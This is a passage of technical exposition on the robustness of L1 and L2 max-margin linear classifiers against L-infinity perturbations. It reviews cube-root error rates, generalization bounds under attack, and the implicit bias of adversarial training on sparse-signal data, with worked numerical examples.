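| | Signal coordinate alone | L1 max-margin classifier | L2 max-margin classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L-infinity radius on the training data | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Error rate on new points | 0% | 10% | 47% |
| Median L-infinity distance from a new point to the boundary | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.0085 |

These are approximate calculations, not published results. The L1 column uses a comparison method for Gaussian matrices that is accurate only for large samples, and the L2 column treats the noise vectors as orthogonal.

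The L1 classifier puts about two-thirds of its L1 norm on roughly 70 noise coordinates. It is still far better than the support vector machine, whose predictions are close to guessing, but it has lost its advantage over a classifier that uses only the correct coordinate.

### Why the error falls only as the cube root

More examples help, but slowly. Scale the weights so that the smallest training margin is 1, and let a be the weight on the signal coordinate. Points with a signal below 1/a in absolute value then need help from the noise weights. There are about 0.8n/a of them. Raising the margins of k points by a fixed amount takes noise weights with an L1 norm of order √k, ignoring logarithms, so the total L1 norm is about

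a + C√(n/a)

for some constant C. This is smallest when a is proportional to n^(1/3), and the second term is then exactly twice the first. That is where the two-thirds comes from.

The noise weights have an L1 norm of order n^(1/3), spread over about n^(2/3) coordinates, so their Euclidean length stays roughly constant while the signal weight a grows. The angle between the classifier and the signal axis therefore shrinks as 1/n^(1/3). For normally distributed inputs, the error rate is this angle divided by π, so it shrinks at the same rate.

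Stojanovic, Donhauser and Yang (2024), in *Tight bounds for maximum ℓ1-margin classifiers*, proved this rate in a more general setting. The inputs are independent standard normal vectors in d dimensions, and each label is the sign of w\*·x for a true weight vector w\* with an L2 norm of 1. If w\* is sparse enough, the error rate of the L1 max-margin classifier is of order

‖w\*‖₁^(2/3) / n^(1/3)

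up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds from above and below, so a better proof can't improve the exponent. It also covers every classifier that separates the data with an L1 margin close to the largest possible, so stopping slightly short of the exact solution doesn't help.

A vector with s nonzero entries and an L2 norm of 1 has an L1 norm of at most √s, so the error is at most of order (s/n)^(1/3). But the same upper bound was already known for any w\* with an L1 norm of at most √s, even if none of its entries is zero. Exact sparsity therefore gives no improvement beyond logarithmic factors. Stojanovic and colleagues contrast the L1 max-margin classifier with others whose error falls as 1/√n or even 1/n when w\* is sparse. With 1,000 times as many examples, the L1 max-margin classifier's error falls by a factor of about 10, while an error that falls as 1/√n shrinks by a factor of about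 32.

The paper explains the slow rate by comparing two margins. It puts the true classifier's margin at order 1/√n and the L1 max-margin classifier's at order 1/n^(1/3). The true classifier's margin is in fact of order 1/n, because it is the smallest absolute value among n normal draws. This widens the gap between the two margins and strengthens the paper's argument.

The theorem is asymptotic, so it doesn't describe datasets of ordinary size. It requires d to lie between a multiple of roughly n^(2/3) and exp(cn^(1/12)), with constants the paper doesn't specify. If the constants were all 1, no d would qualify until n reached about 10¹⁷. The heuristic argument and the calculation for 100 points suggest that the effect appears at much smaller n.

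### Bounds from one-bit compressed sensing

The earlier upper bound comes from *AdaBoost and robust one-bit compressed sensing* (Chinot, Kuchelmeister and colleagues, 2022), which first appeared as a preprint in 2021. One-bit compressed sensing means recovering a sparse vector from only the signs of its inner products with known random vectors, which is the same as learning w\* from labelled examples.

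Chinot and colleagues allow wrong labels and a wider range of inputs. An adversary who knows all the data may choose which labels to flip, as long as the share flipped goes to zero as n grows. The coordinates must be independent, symmetric and identically distributed, but their tails can be heavier than those of a normal distribution. The result applies to any classifier with at least half the maximum L1 margin, including AdaBoost when its number of steps grows at most about linearly with n.

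| Result | Inputs | Wrong labels | Error rate on new points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinot and colleagues | Normal, or Student-t with enough degrees of freedom | A vanishing share, chosen by an adversary | At most ((s + number of wrong labels)/n)^(1/3), up to logarithms |
| Stojanovic and colleagues, clean labels | Normal | None | Of order (‖w\*‖₁²/n)^(1/3), up to logarithms |
| Stojanovic and colleagues, noisy labels | Normal | A constant share, at random | Of order 1/√log(d/n) |

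For some other distributions, such as the uniform and Laplace, Chinot and colleagues prove an exponent of only 2/25 instead of 1/3. The smaller exponent is probably due to a weakness in the proof. In their simulations, with five signal coordinates and ten times as many coordinates as examples, the error rates for normal, Student-t, uniform and Laplace inputs looked the same.

They also show that the largest L1 margin can't be much above 1/n^(1/3) for normal inputs and clean labels. By linear programming duality, this margin is at most the L-infinity norm of any weighted average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ. If there is a single signal coordinate, we can average the n^(2/3) points closest to the boundary. Their average signal is of order n^(2/3)/n, or 1/n^(1/3). Averaging also reduces each noise coordinate to order 1/√(n^(2/3)), which is also 1/n^(1/3).

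Based on the simulations, Chinot and colleagues thought that AdaBoost might learn faster when w\* is exactly sparse and all labels are correct, but they left the question open. The lower bound by Stojanovic and colleagues rules this out for the L1 max-margin classifier.

The proofs by Chinot and colleagues exclude inputs whose coordinates are all ±1, but the L1 classifier can work perfectly on such inputs. No L1 margin can exceed 1 on these data, and a signal coordinate that equals the label reaches 1 by itself. Another solution exists only if some noise coordinate, or its negative, matches the label at every training point. With 100 examples and 10,000 noise coordinates, the probability of such a match is below 10⁻²⁵. So the L1 max-margin classifier can find the signal without normally distributed inputs or a large sample, but only if the signal is bounded away from zero.

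### What the error rate says about the radius

As with the support vector machine, a low error rate doesn't guarantee a large L-infinity radius. For normally distributed inputs, the error depends only on the angle between w and w\*. The typical L-infinity distance from a new point to the boundary is proportional to ‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁, which depends on how the weights are spread over the coordinates.

With one signal coordinate, a classifier with an error rate of 1 per cent has weights 1.8 degrees from the signal axis. If this deviation is spread evenly over 10,000 noise coordinates, the L1 norm of the weights is about 4.1 times their L2 norm, and the median distance to the boundary is about a quarter of what it would be with the signal coordinate alone. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the distance can shrink by a factor of about 17. A large distance doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a classifier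 that uses a single noise coordinate has a median distance of 0.67 but is wrong half the time.

From the appendix by Stojanovic and colleagues, we can calculate how much closer typical points are to the L1 max-margin classifier's boundary than to the true classifier's when labels are clean. The part of the learned weight vector along w\* has a third of the total L1 norm but, for large n, almost all of the L2 norm, so the typical distance to the boundary approaches a third of the true classifier's. Adding examples drives the error to zero but doesn't remove this factor of three.

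### Random label errors

The loss is larger if a constant share of the training labels is wrong. When all labels are correct, increasing the signal weight leaves fewer points that the classifier must fit using the noise weights. If some labels are flipped, a larger signal weight also pushes those points further onto the wrong side, and the noise weights have to compensate. The signal weight therefore stays bounded as n grows, while the noise weights must still fit a constant share of the training points.

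Stojanovic and colleagues prove that the error rate nevertheless goes to zero as d/n goes to infinity, at the rate 1/√log(d/n). This is an example of benign overfitting, in which a classifier fits wrong labels but still predicts new ones well. Adding noise coordinates reduces the error because more of them happen to match the training labels, so the classifier can fit those labels with less weight on noise. But the improvement is slow. Halving the error requires quadrupling log(d/n), for example by going from 100 coordinates per example to 100 million.

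The L-infinity radius can shrink even when the error rate does not rise. The L1 norm of the weights is of order √(n/log(d/n)), and almost all of it is on noise coordinates. With a fixed number of signal coordinates, the typical L-infinity distance to the boundary is therefore of order √(log(d/n)/n). If n and d both grow by a factor of 100, this distance falls by a factor of ten, while the error rate stays about the same. With noisy labels, the L1 max-margin classifier can be accurate but not robust to L-infinity perturbations, like the support vector machine.

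### A signal spread over every coordinate

As in the example with images of lines, the L1 norm offers no advantage when every coordinate is equally informative. On some data of this kind, sparse weights can't separate the classes. One example is a training set containing every input of 10,000 coordinates equal to ±1 in which at least 7,500 coordinates agree with the label. For any weights, the worst input has its 2,500 disagreeing coordinates where the weights are largest. If a classifier uses k coordinates or fewer, the 2,500 largest weights make up at least a share 2,500/k of the L1 norm, so the radius is at most 1 − 5,000/k. A separator needs a positive radius, so it must use more than 5,000 coordinates.

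Equal weights on all 10,000 coordinates give a radius of 0.5, which is the maximum. Reordering the coordinates doesn't change the dataset, so equal weights are also the L2 max-margin solution, and the two classifiers are identical.

Rotating the inputs can turn a sparse signal into a dense one. If we rotate the running example with the fixed signal of ±5 so that the signal direction has equal entries in all coordinates, each coordinate has a mean of only 0.05y. The average margin of any classifier on new points is then at most 0.05 times its L1 norm, so the best typical L-infinity radius falls from 5 to 0.05.

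The support vector machine's accuracy is still 99.4 per cent, because rotation doesn't affect it. Its typical radius on new points hardly changes, from 0.031 to about 0.028, but the best possible radius is much smaller after the rotation, so the support vector machine goes from 0.6 per cent of the best possible radius to 56 per cent.

The L1 max-margin classifier, which was perfect before the rotation, now fits mostly noise. The same approximate method as above gives it an accuracy of about 63 per cent on new points. It still has the larger radius on the training data, about 0.31 compared with 0.14, but this is of little use when more than a third of its predictions on new points are wrong.

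The two datasets differ only in how the signal lies relative to the coordinate axes, so the L1 classifier's large advantage requires a signal that is sparse in the coordinates used to measure the perturbation, not just in some other representation of the data. If the perturbation were instead bounded along the original axes, minimizing the L1 norm in those coordinates would again select only the signal.

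### L1 methods that tolerate small margins

Rotation changes what any classifier can achieve, but the failure near the boundary is specific to maximizing the smallest margin. Other methods that use the L1 norm can find the signal in the same data. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust One-bit Compressive Sensing* (Zhang, Yi and Jin, 2014) gave a method with a closed-form solution, which Stojanovic and colleagues cite as an L1-penalized classifier that maximizes the average margin and adapts to sparsity. With the L2 norm of the weights limited to 1, the solution is again the soft-thresholded average of the yᵢxᵢ, and the threshold is the strength of the L1 penalty. A point near the boundary barely affects the signal entry of this average, and no constraint forces the classifier to give that point a large margin.

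In the running example with a normally distributed signal, the signal entry of the average is about 0.80, while the noise entries have a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only the signal coordinate in more than 99 per cent of training sets. The resulting classifier makes no errors on new points and has a median distance of 0.67 to the boundary, compared with an error rate of 10 per cent and a median distance of 0.24 for the L1 max-margin classifier. Its smallest training radius is only about 0.01, so it trades robustness at a few training points for robustness on new data.

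Wrong labels also do less damage here. If 10 per cent of the labels are flipped at random, the signal entry falls to about 0.64, but the same threshold still isolates the signal in roughly 95 per cent of training sets. Plan and Vershynin (2012), in *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression*, prove a general result of this kind for a convex program that needs on the order of s log(2d/s) examples and only requires the labels to be positively correlated with w\*·x.

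The soft-margin L1 classifier, which minimizes the hinge loss under a limit on the L1 norm of the weights, also has a recovery guarantee. Kolleck and Vybíral (2015), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of ℓ1-norm Support Vector Machines*, prove that for normally distributed inputs and correct labels, this classifier approximates an s-sparse w\* to a fixed accuracy from a number of examples proportional to s log d.

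This guarantee doesn't prove that the soft-margin classifier beats exact margin maximization. The bound on the error contains a term 1/r, where r is the scale of the inputs, and the required number of examples grows with r². Reducing the error to δ therefore takes on the order of 1/δ⁴ examples, more than the 1/δ³ that the L1 max-margin classifier needs. With the paper's explicit constants, one signal coordinate among 10,000 requires about 300 million examples before the theorem guarantees anything. Kolleck and Vybíral don't claim that their bound is the best possible, so the soft-margin classifier may do much better in practice.

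A method can also tolerate small margins without allowing training errors. Plan and Vershynin's *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming* (2011) recovers w\* with a linear program. According to Chinot and colleagues, the program requires correct labels but replaces the smallest margin with the average, and its best available error bound is also a cube-root rate. It is therefore unclear how much using the average margin helps on its own.

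Stopping coordinate descent early is another possibility. In the running example with a normally distributed signal, the first step selects the signal coordinate because its average of 0.80 exceeds every noise average. With the exponential loss and small steps, the algorithm keeps selecting it until its weight reaches about 1.3. By then the points near the boundary dominate the loss, and some noise coordinate has a larger partial derivative than the signal coordinate. Stopping before this point would give a classifier that uses only the signal. Stojanovic and colleagues leave open whether early stopping achieves the faster error rates in general, and whether boosting with a different loss, such as one with a polynomial tail, would achieve them without early stopping.

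## Bounds and simulations for robust accuracy on new data, 2018 to 2024

The results so far on new data depend on detailed assumptions about how the inputs are distributed. A generalization bound needs far fewer assumptions. It limits how much a classifier's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data, using only general quantities such as the norm of the weights and the number of examples.

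Accuracy under attack can be much lower on new data than on training data. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite a neural network for CIFAR-10 images with about 96 per cent accuracy under attack on its training images but only 47 per cent on test images. They ask whether theory can explain such a gap in linear classifiers, and whether keeping a particular norm of the weights small would reduce it.

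### Fitting random signs

Their analysis uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit pure chance. For training inputs x₁, …, x_n and a set F of functions, it is

R(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and E averages over these random signs. In other words, one replaces the labels with coin flips, picks the function in F that matches them best, and records how good the match is. If F can match almost any pattern of coin flips, a good fit to the real labels says little about new data.

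For a loss between 0 and 1, a standard theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in F satisfies

expected loss ≤ training loss + 2R + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where R is the complexity of the losses. If the loss changes by at most one unit per unit of margin, R is at most the complexity of the margins.

For linear classifiers with ‖w‖ ≤ W, the complexity is W/n times the dual norm of Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ, averaged over the random signs σᵢ. In the running example with 100 training points, 10,000 noise coordinates and a signal of ±5, this is about 10W if the limit is on the L2 norm and 0.5W if it is on the L1 norm. The random signs mostly cancel within each coordinate, so no single coordinate fits them well, but a classifier with an L2 limit can combine thousands of poor fits.

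### What an L-infinity attack adds

An attack can lower each example's margin by up to ε‖w‖₁. Because this term is the same for every example, the formula for Rademacher complexity multiplies it by the average of the random signs, which is typically about 1/√n in size. When this average is negative, a larger L1 norm increases the correlation with the signs. The attack can therefore increase the complexity by about ε/√n times the largest L1 norm of any classifier in the set.

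This largest norm is W if the limit applies to the L1 norm, but √d W if it applies to the L2 norm. Yin and colleagues proved that the complexity is never smaller under attack than without one, and that it must grow with a power of d if the limit applies to any Lp norm with p > 1, but not if it applies to the L1 norm. Their upper bound for linear classifiers with more than two classes has a similar dimension-dependent term.

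Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the result to attacks in any norm. If the attacker has an Lr budget of ε and the weights have an Lp norm of at most W, the complexity under attack is at most the ordinary complexity plus

εW/(2√n) · max(d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p), 1).

It is also at least as large as the ordinary complexity, and at least as large as this extra term divided by √2. The upper bound is therefore never more than about 2.4 times the lower one. (A step in the earlier proof by Yin and colleagues fails when the effect of the attack outweighs the data, but this proof doesn't need that step.)

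For an L-infinity attack, 1/r is zero. With d = 10,000, n = 100, ε = 0.05 and W = 1, the extra terms in the upper bound are:

| Norm limited to W | Dimension factor | Extra term |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| L2 | 100 | 0.25 |
| L-infinity | 10,000 | 25 |

Against a Euclidean attacker, the factor is 1 for both the L1 and the L2 limit. More generally, it is 1 whenever 1/r + 1/p is at least 1.

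Yin and colleagues cite a result by Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal that an attack doesn't increase the VC dimension of linear classifiers. A bound based on VC dimension therefore can't explain why robustness is harder to carry over to new data. VC dimension is an older complexity measure that depends on the number of coordinates and ignores the size of the weights.

### Tests on handwritten digits

Yin and colleagues tested both predictions by adversarially training linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images at a time. A stronger L1 penalty reduced the difference between the error under attack on test images and on training images. But they reported only this difference, which a penalty can reduce by making the classifier worse on the training images, so the results don't establish that the penalty improved robust accuracy.

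In the second experiment, the images had 196, 784 or 3,136 pixels, and the difference grew with the number of pixels. To enlarge an image, Yin and colleagues replaced each pixel with four copies at half its brightness, which preserves the image's Euclidean length. But halving the brightness also doubles the strength of the attack relative to each pixel. For a linear classifier, training on the enlarged images with a given ε is equivalent to training on the originals with 2ε.

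Tanay and Griffin, by contrast, had kept the brightness of each pixel when they enlarged MNIST images, and the change per pixel needed to fool their classifier stayed the same. The dimension term in the L2 bound, ε√d, fits both cases. Quadrupling the number of pixels doubles this term, but if each pixel keeps its brightness, the Euclidean length of the image doubles too.

### The norm of the true weights

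The comparison of extra terms uses the same limit W for both sets of classifiers, which isn't always fair. If the correct classifier has a single nonzero weight, the L1 limit has a clear advantage. If it has 10,000 equal weights, an L1 limit must be 100 times as large as an L2 limit to include it, which exactly cancels the advantage in the table.

Proposition 3.2 of *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, by Tsilivis, Frank, Srebro and Kempe, assumes that some true weight vector w\* labels every possible input correctly even under attack. It compares the classifier with the smallest L1 norm and the one with the smallest L2 norm, among those with a margin of at least 1 at every training point under attack. The first is the ordinary L1 max-margin classifier, because the attack lowers the ratio of margin to L1 norm by ε for every w and so doesn't change which w is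 best. The second generally differs from the support vector machine.

For an L-infinity attack, the robust error on new data is at most 2/√n times

- (‖x‖∞ √(2 ln(2d)) + ε) · ‖w\*‖₁ for the L1 classifier,
- (‖x‖₂ + ε√d) · ‖w\*‖₂ for the L2 classifier,

plus the same 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) as before. The norms of x are the largest in the training set. The main text of the paper prints 1/(2√n) in place of 2/√n, but the proof gives 2/√n. The proof also requires w\* to be scaled so that its margin under attack is at least 1.

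The Euclidean length of the worst perturbation is ε√d, so the L2 bound adds the length of the perturbation to the length of the input. A small ε makes little difference if the input is about √d long, but if the input has only a few nonzero coordinates, the perturbation can be much longer than the input.

### Four combinations of sparse and dense

Tsilivis and colleagues compared the bounds for sparse and dense w\* and for sparse and dense inputs. The table gives the values of the two expressions above for d = 512, the dimension of their simulations. Sparse vectors have four nonzero entries, and every nonzero entry in any vector is ±1. Rescaling w\* multiplies both expressions in a row by the same factor, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

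| True weights | Inputs | L1 classifier | L2 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Dense | 15 + 4ε | 45 + 45ε |
| Sparse | Sparse | 15 + 4ε | 4 + 45ε |
| Dense | Dense | 1,906 + 512ε | 512 + 512ε |
| Dense | Sparse | 1,906 + 512ε | 45 + 512ε |

When the weights are sparse and the inputs are dense, as in the noise-coordinate model, the L1 classifier has the better bound with or without an attack. The L2 classifier's bound gets worse as the L2 norm of the input grows and, under attack, as the L2 norm of the perturbation grows.

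When both the weights and the inputs are sparse, the L1 and L2 bounds are similar without an attack, apart from a logarithmic factor that favours L2. The L1 bound becomes smaller once ε exceeds about 0.26. In this case, the attack itself makes the choice of norm important, and the effect grows with the number of coordinates d because the L2 bound contains ε√d.

When the weights and inputs are both dense, the attack adds the same amount to both bounds. The L2 bound is smaller at every ε, but only by a logarithmic factor in the other term, so Tsilivis and colleagues expected the two methods to perform about equally under stronger attacks.

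With dense weights and sparse inputs, L2 has a large advantage. Strong attacks can't reverse it, because the assumption of a robust w\* rules them out. An input with four nonzero entries gives w\* a margin of at most 4, while the L1 norm of w\* is 512, so ε can't exceed 4/512, or about 0.008. At such a small ε, the attack adds at most 4 to either bound. These bounds therefore suggest that the usual advice to penalize the L1 norm against L-infinity attacks is wrong for such data.

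### Coordinate descent against gradient descent

To test these predictions, Tsilivis and colleagues generated data in 512 dimensions and labeled each point x by the sign of w\*·x. Dense vectors had independent standard normal entries. Sparse vectors had entries of −1, 0 or +1, with four nonzero entries on average. The training sets ranged from 64 to 1,024 points.

In simulations, Tsilivis and colleagues compared coordinate descent and gradient descent on the exponential loss, with each training point replaced by its worst perturbation. By a theorem in the same paper, these methods lead to the L1 and L2 classifiers of Proposition 3.2 when the steps are very small. For each training set, they first ran coordinate descent without perturbations for 100,000 steps to estimate ε\*, the largest L-infinity radius that any linear classifier can have on those points. They then trained both methods with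 an ε below ε\* and tested them on 262,144 new points with the same ε.

The reported measure is accuracy on the training points minus accuracy on new points, both under attack. The two methods reached 100 per cent on the training points in nearly all runs, so this difference is essentially the robust error on new data. That makes the results easier to interpret than those of the MNIST experiment with an L1 penalty.

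With four active weights and dense inputs, coordinate descent did better than gradient descent even without perturbations, and its lead grew when ε was a quarter of ε\*, which agrees with the bounds. With dense weights and dense inputs, the two methods performed similarly without perturbations, roughly as expected, but with perturbations coordinate descent was ahead by more than 20 percentage points when there were few training points. Gradient descent on a diagonal network, where each weight is a difference of two squares, also did better than ordinary gradient descent.

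In the simulations, coordinate descent's lead grew as ε rose from zero to a quarter of ε\*, but the methods became more alike at larger values of ε. When ε equals ε\*, only classifiers with the largest possible L-infinity radius still label every training point correctly under attack, so both methods must find the same solution.

Gradient descent kept its advantage in some runs with dense weights and sparse inputs, even under attack, as the bounds predicted. The results for sparse weights and sparse inputs are harder to interpret because the paper's appendix describes the inputs as normally distributed, which would make them dense. If they instead had about four nonzero entries in random positions, as the name of the case implies, about 97 per cent would share no nonzero coordinate with w\*. For these inputs, w\*·x would be zero and the class label would be undefined.

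### Why the bounds missed the dense case

Tsilivis and colleagues note that coordinate descent did better on dense data than the bounds suggested. One reason is that the bounds assume w\* labels every input correctly under attack. The simulated data violate this assumption because normally distributed inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary of w\*, so an attack with any positive ε can make w\* mislabel some of them.

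An approximate calculation shows how far the simulations are from this assumption. (The numbers below come from the same comparison method for Gaussian matrices as earlier examples, not from the paper.) With 64 training points and dense weights and inputs, ε\* is about 0.25, so a quarter of it is about 0.06. For an attack of this size:

| | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | L1 norm divided by L2 norm |
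|---|---|---|---|
| True weights w\* | 100% | 26% | 18 |
| L1 classifier | 55% | 40% | 6 |
| L2 classifier, trained for this ε | 59% | 25% | 14 |

The L1 classifier is hardly better than guessing without an attack, but it has a higher robust accuracy than the true weights. It uses only about 60 of the 512 coordinates, so its L1 norm is small relative to its Euclidean length. A typical new input is therefore farther in L-infinity distance from the L1 classifier's boundary than from the boundary given by the true weights, and the attack flips fewer of the L1 classifier's correct predictions.

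The calculated difference of 15 points is smaller than the reported one, perhaps because the simulations stopped before the methods reached their limits. But it still suggests that coordinate descent does better here without learning the true weights any better. The paper's experiment with dense weights and inputs and training at half of ε\* also suggests this, since gradient descent was more accurate on unperturbed new points even though coordinate descent was more robust.

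Even where the assumption holds, an upper bound only limits how large the error can be, so a method with a bound of 50 per cent can still have a lower error than one with a bound of 30 per cent. The lower bounds by Awasthi and colleagues don't show which method has the lower error either. They apply to the complexity of the whole set of classifiers within a norm limit, which depends on how well the best of them can fit random signs. The max-margin classifier is one member of that set, and it may do much better than the set as a whole.

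The bounds are also very loose at ordinary sample sizes. In the running example with ε = 0.05, the 95 per cent confidence bounds on the robust error are about 1.3 for the L1 classifier and 4.7 for the L2 classifier. Error rates cannot exceed 1, so neither bound is informative. For the bounds to guarantee a robust error below 10 per cent, L1 would need about 22,000 examples and L2 about 230,000. Yet the L1 max-margin classifier usually finds the signal coordinate from a single example, because a signal of 5 is larger than all 10,000 noise values in more than 99 per cent of cases.

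Using the norms of the learned classifiers instead of those of w\* still leaves the bounds far above 1 for the dense example with 64 points, at about 21 for L1 and 4 for L2 before the confidence term. The L1 classifier still has the worse bound, although its robust accuracy is higher.

The bounds are more useful for showing which properties of the data matter, namely the sparsity of the true weights and of the inputs. They correctly predicted that L1 does better with sparse weights and dense inputs, and that L2 can keep its advantage with dense weights and sparse inputs. Predicting the size of the difference requires calculating the error itself for a particular distribution. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) does this for adversarial training in the limit of many coordinates and examples.

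## Adversarial training on sparse-signal data, 2019 to 2026

Adversarial training moves each training point to its worst perturbation of size ε before computing the loss. For a linear classifier and an L-infinity attack, this puts an L1 term inside the loss, so gradient descent no longer leads to the support vector machine. On sparse-signal data, the new limiting classifier can be much sparser and more robust. The gain in sparsity depends on ε, and training to the limit can still give a classifier that does worse on new data than one from stopping early.

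### The loss under attack

An L-infinity attacker can lower any margin by up to ε‖w‖₁. The exponential loss on the worst perturbed points is therefore

L_ε(w) = Σᵢ exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + ε‖w‖₁),

and the logistic version is the sum of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + ε‖w‖₁)). Setting ε = 0 gives the ordinary losses.

The extra term is the same for every example, so the exponential loss factorizes into exp(ε‖w‖₁) times the ordinary loss. Taking logarithms gives

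log L_ε(w) = log L₀(w) + ε‖w‖₁.

Adversarial training thus adds an L1 penalty to the logarithm of the loss, whereas the usual L1 penalty is added to the loss itself. On separable data, the usual penalty eventually stops w from growing, because the loss cannot fall below zero. The logarithm of the loss can fall without limit, roughly as fast as the smallest margin rises, so w keeps growing despite the penalty if some direction raises the smallest margin by more than ε per unit of L1 norm.

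Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of

Σᵢ exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + ε‖w‖₁) · (yᵢxᵢ − ε sign(w)).

This is the ordinary step with the perturbed points in place of the original ones.

### Where gradient descent converges

As before, ε\* is the largest L-infinity radius that any linear classifier has on the training data. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved that for ε below ε\* and small enough steps, w approaches the direction of the solution to

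minimize ‖w‖₂ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖₁ ≥ 1 for every i.

This is the support vector machine for a dataset in which every training point has become a cube with sides of length 2ε. The solution has an L-infinity radius of at least ε, because otherwise it would violate a constraint.

Li and colleagues also showed that the same classifier minimizes

‖w‖₂ + λ‖w‖₁

among all w with ordinary margins of at least 1, for some λ that depends on ε and the data. At ε = 0, λ is zero and the solution is the support vector machine. As ε increases, the L1 norm counts for more. With the smallest margin fixed at 1, the radius is 1/‖w‖₁, so increasing ε never lowers the radius on the training data.

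*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* extends the result to steepest descent in other norms with infinitesimally small steps. The norm that defines the algorithm replaces the L2 norm in both problems. For sign descent, the sum becomes ‖w‖∞ + λ‖w‖₁.

As ε approaches ε\*, all these methods approach the L1 max-margin classifier, which coordinate descent reaches at every smaller ε too. (If several classifiers share the largest radius, different methods can still approach different ones.)

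### Shrinking the weights in the exact example

The single training point (1, 0.01, …, 0.01), with 10,000 weak coordinates, shows how the limit changes with ε. All its entries are positive, so negative weights can only reduce the margin. For non-negative weights, the margin under attack is

Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − ε).

This is the ordinary margin for a point with ε subtracted from every entry. The best weights relative to the L2 norm are therefore proportional to that shifted point, with zero in place of any negative entry. For ε up to 0.01, they are

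w = (1 − ε, 0.01 − ε, …, 0.01 − ε),

and the L-infinity radius is

[(1 − ε) + 100(0.01 − ε)] / [(1 − ε) + 10,000(0.01 − ε)].

| Training ε | Weight on the strong coordinate | Weight on each weak coordinate | Weak coordinates' share of the L1 norm | L-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.020 |
| 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 98% | 0.029 |
| 0.009 | 0.991 | 0.001 | 91% | 0.099 |
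| 0.0099 | 0.9901 | 0.0001 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0% | 1 |

Training at ε = 0.005 halves the weak weights but hardly improves robustness, because 10,000 small weights still make up most of the L1 norm. Nearly all the improvement comes as ε approaches 0.01, the size of the weak coordinates. Any ε between 0.01 and 1 gives the same sparse classifier.

The support vector machine already has a radius of 0.0198, so it withstands every attack in the table. Training accuracy under attack is 100 per cent in every row, so it can't distinguish a radius of 0.02 from a radius of 1. The attack changes the classifier because it changes the Euclidean margin. At ε = 0.01, the attacked weak coordinates contribute nothing to the margin, while any weight on them still lengthens w.

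Removing the weak weights requires a λ of only about 0.0101. The dense solution's L1 norm is 71 times its L2 norm, so even a small coefficient makes the L1 term comparable to the L2 term.

Sign descent, by contrast, gives equal weight to every coordinate larger than ε, so its radius stays at 0.0101 for all ε below 0.01 and jumps to 1 just above that value. Adam often approximates sign descent, so training with Adam and a slightly too small ε might bring no benefit on this data, although the theorem doesn't cover Adam.

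### Soft-thresholding for Gaussian classes

The shrinkage in the exact example is soft-thresholding. Dobriban and colleagues use the same operation to maximize robust accuracy on new points when the inputs are normally distributed with mean yμ.

The two problems coincide when the classes are equally common. If each coordinate has noise with standard deviation σ, the margin under attack is normally distributed with mean w·μ − ε‖w‖₁ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The robust accuracy is therefore

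Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) ).

Maximizing it means maximizing the Euclidean margin under attack for a training set containing only the point μ, so the solution is the same. Dobriban and colleagues credit this balanced case to earlier work and extend it to classes of unequal size, which changes only the offset, not the weights.

Suppose the exact example is now the mean of a normal distribution with σ = 0.5. The best classifier then depends on the attack:

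| Attack size | Dense weights (1, 0.01, …, 0.01) | Strong coordinate alone | Mean soft-thresholded by the attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| 0.005 | 98.3% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.01 | 91.9% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| 0.02 | 48.9% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

With noise, averaging the weak coordinates improves accuracy. Partial shrinkage is best against an attack of 0.005, even though it barely increased the radius in the noiseless example. Removing the weak coordinates becomes optimal at 0.01, as it did in that example.

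### Training points instead of a known mean

Soft-thresholding also describes the limit of adversarial training on many points, where it applies to a weighted average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ. As Li and colleagues note, the limiting w is a combination of the vectors yᵢxᵢ − ε sign(w) with non-negative coefficients, and only the points with the smallest margin have positive coefficients. Dividing by the sum of the coefficients turns the yᵢxᵢ terms into a weighted average. Each weight is then the corresponding entry of that average moved toward zero by ε, or zero if the entry is between −ε and ε.

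In the running example with 100 training points, 10,000 noise coordinates and a signal of ±5, the points receive nearly equal coefficients when ε is small, so adversarial training gives almost exactly the soft-thresholded plain average described earlier. The last row below does not rely on this approximation.

| Training ε | Typical L-infinity radius on new points | Robust accuracy at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
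| 0 | 0.031 | 6.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.062 | About 77% |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | Over 99.9% |
| About 0.29 or more, and below 5 | 5 | 100% |

In the last row, ε exceeds the L1 margin of the noise alone (about 0.29). The attack then removes more margin through the noise weights than those weights add, so the best classifier uses only the signal coordinate.

This gives a practical reason to train with an ε larger than the expected attack's. The weak coordinates in the exact example required an ε equal to their real size. For noise coordinates, the required ε depends on how well chance patterns can fit the training set, and falls as the number of examples grows.

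### Worse results from training to the limit

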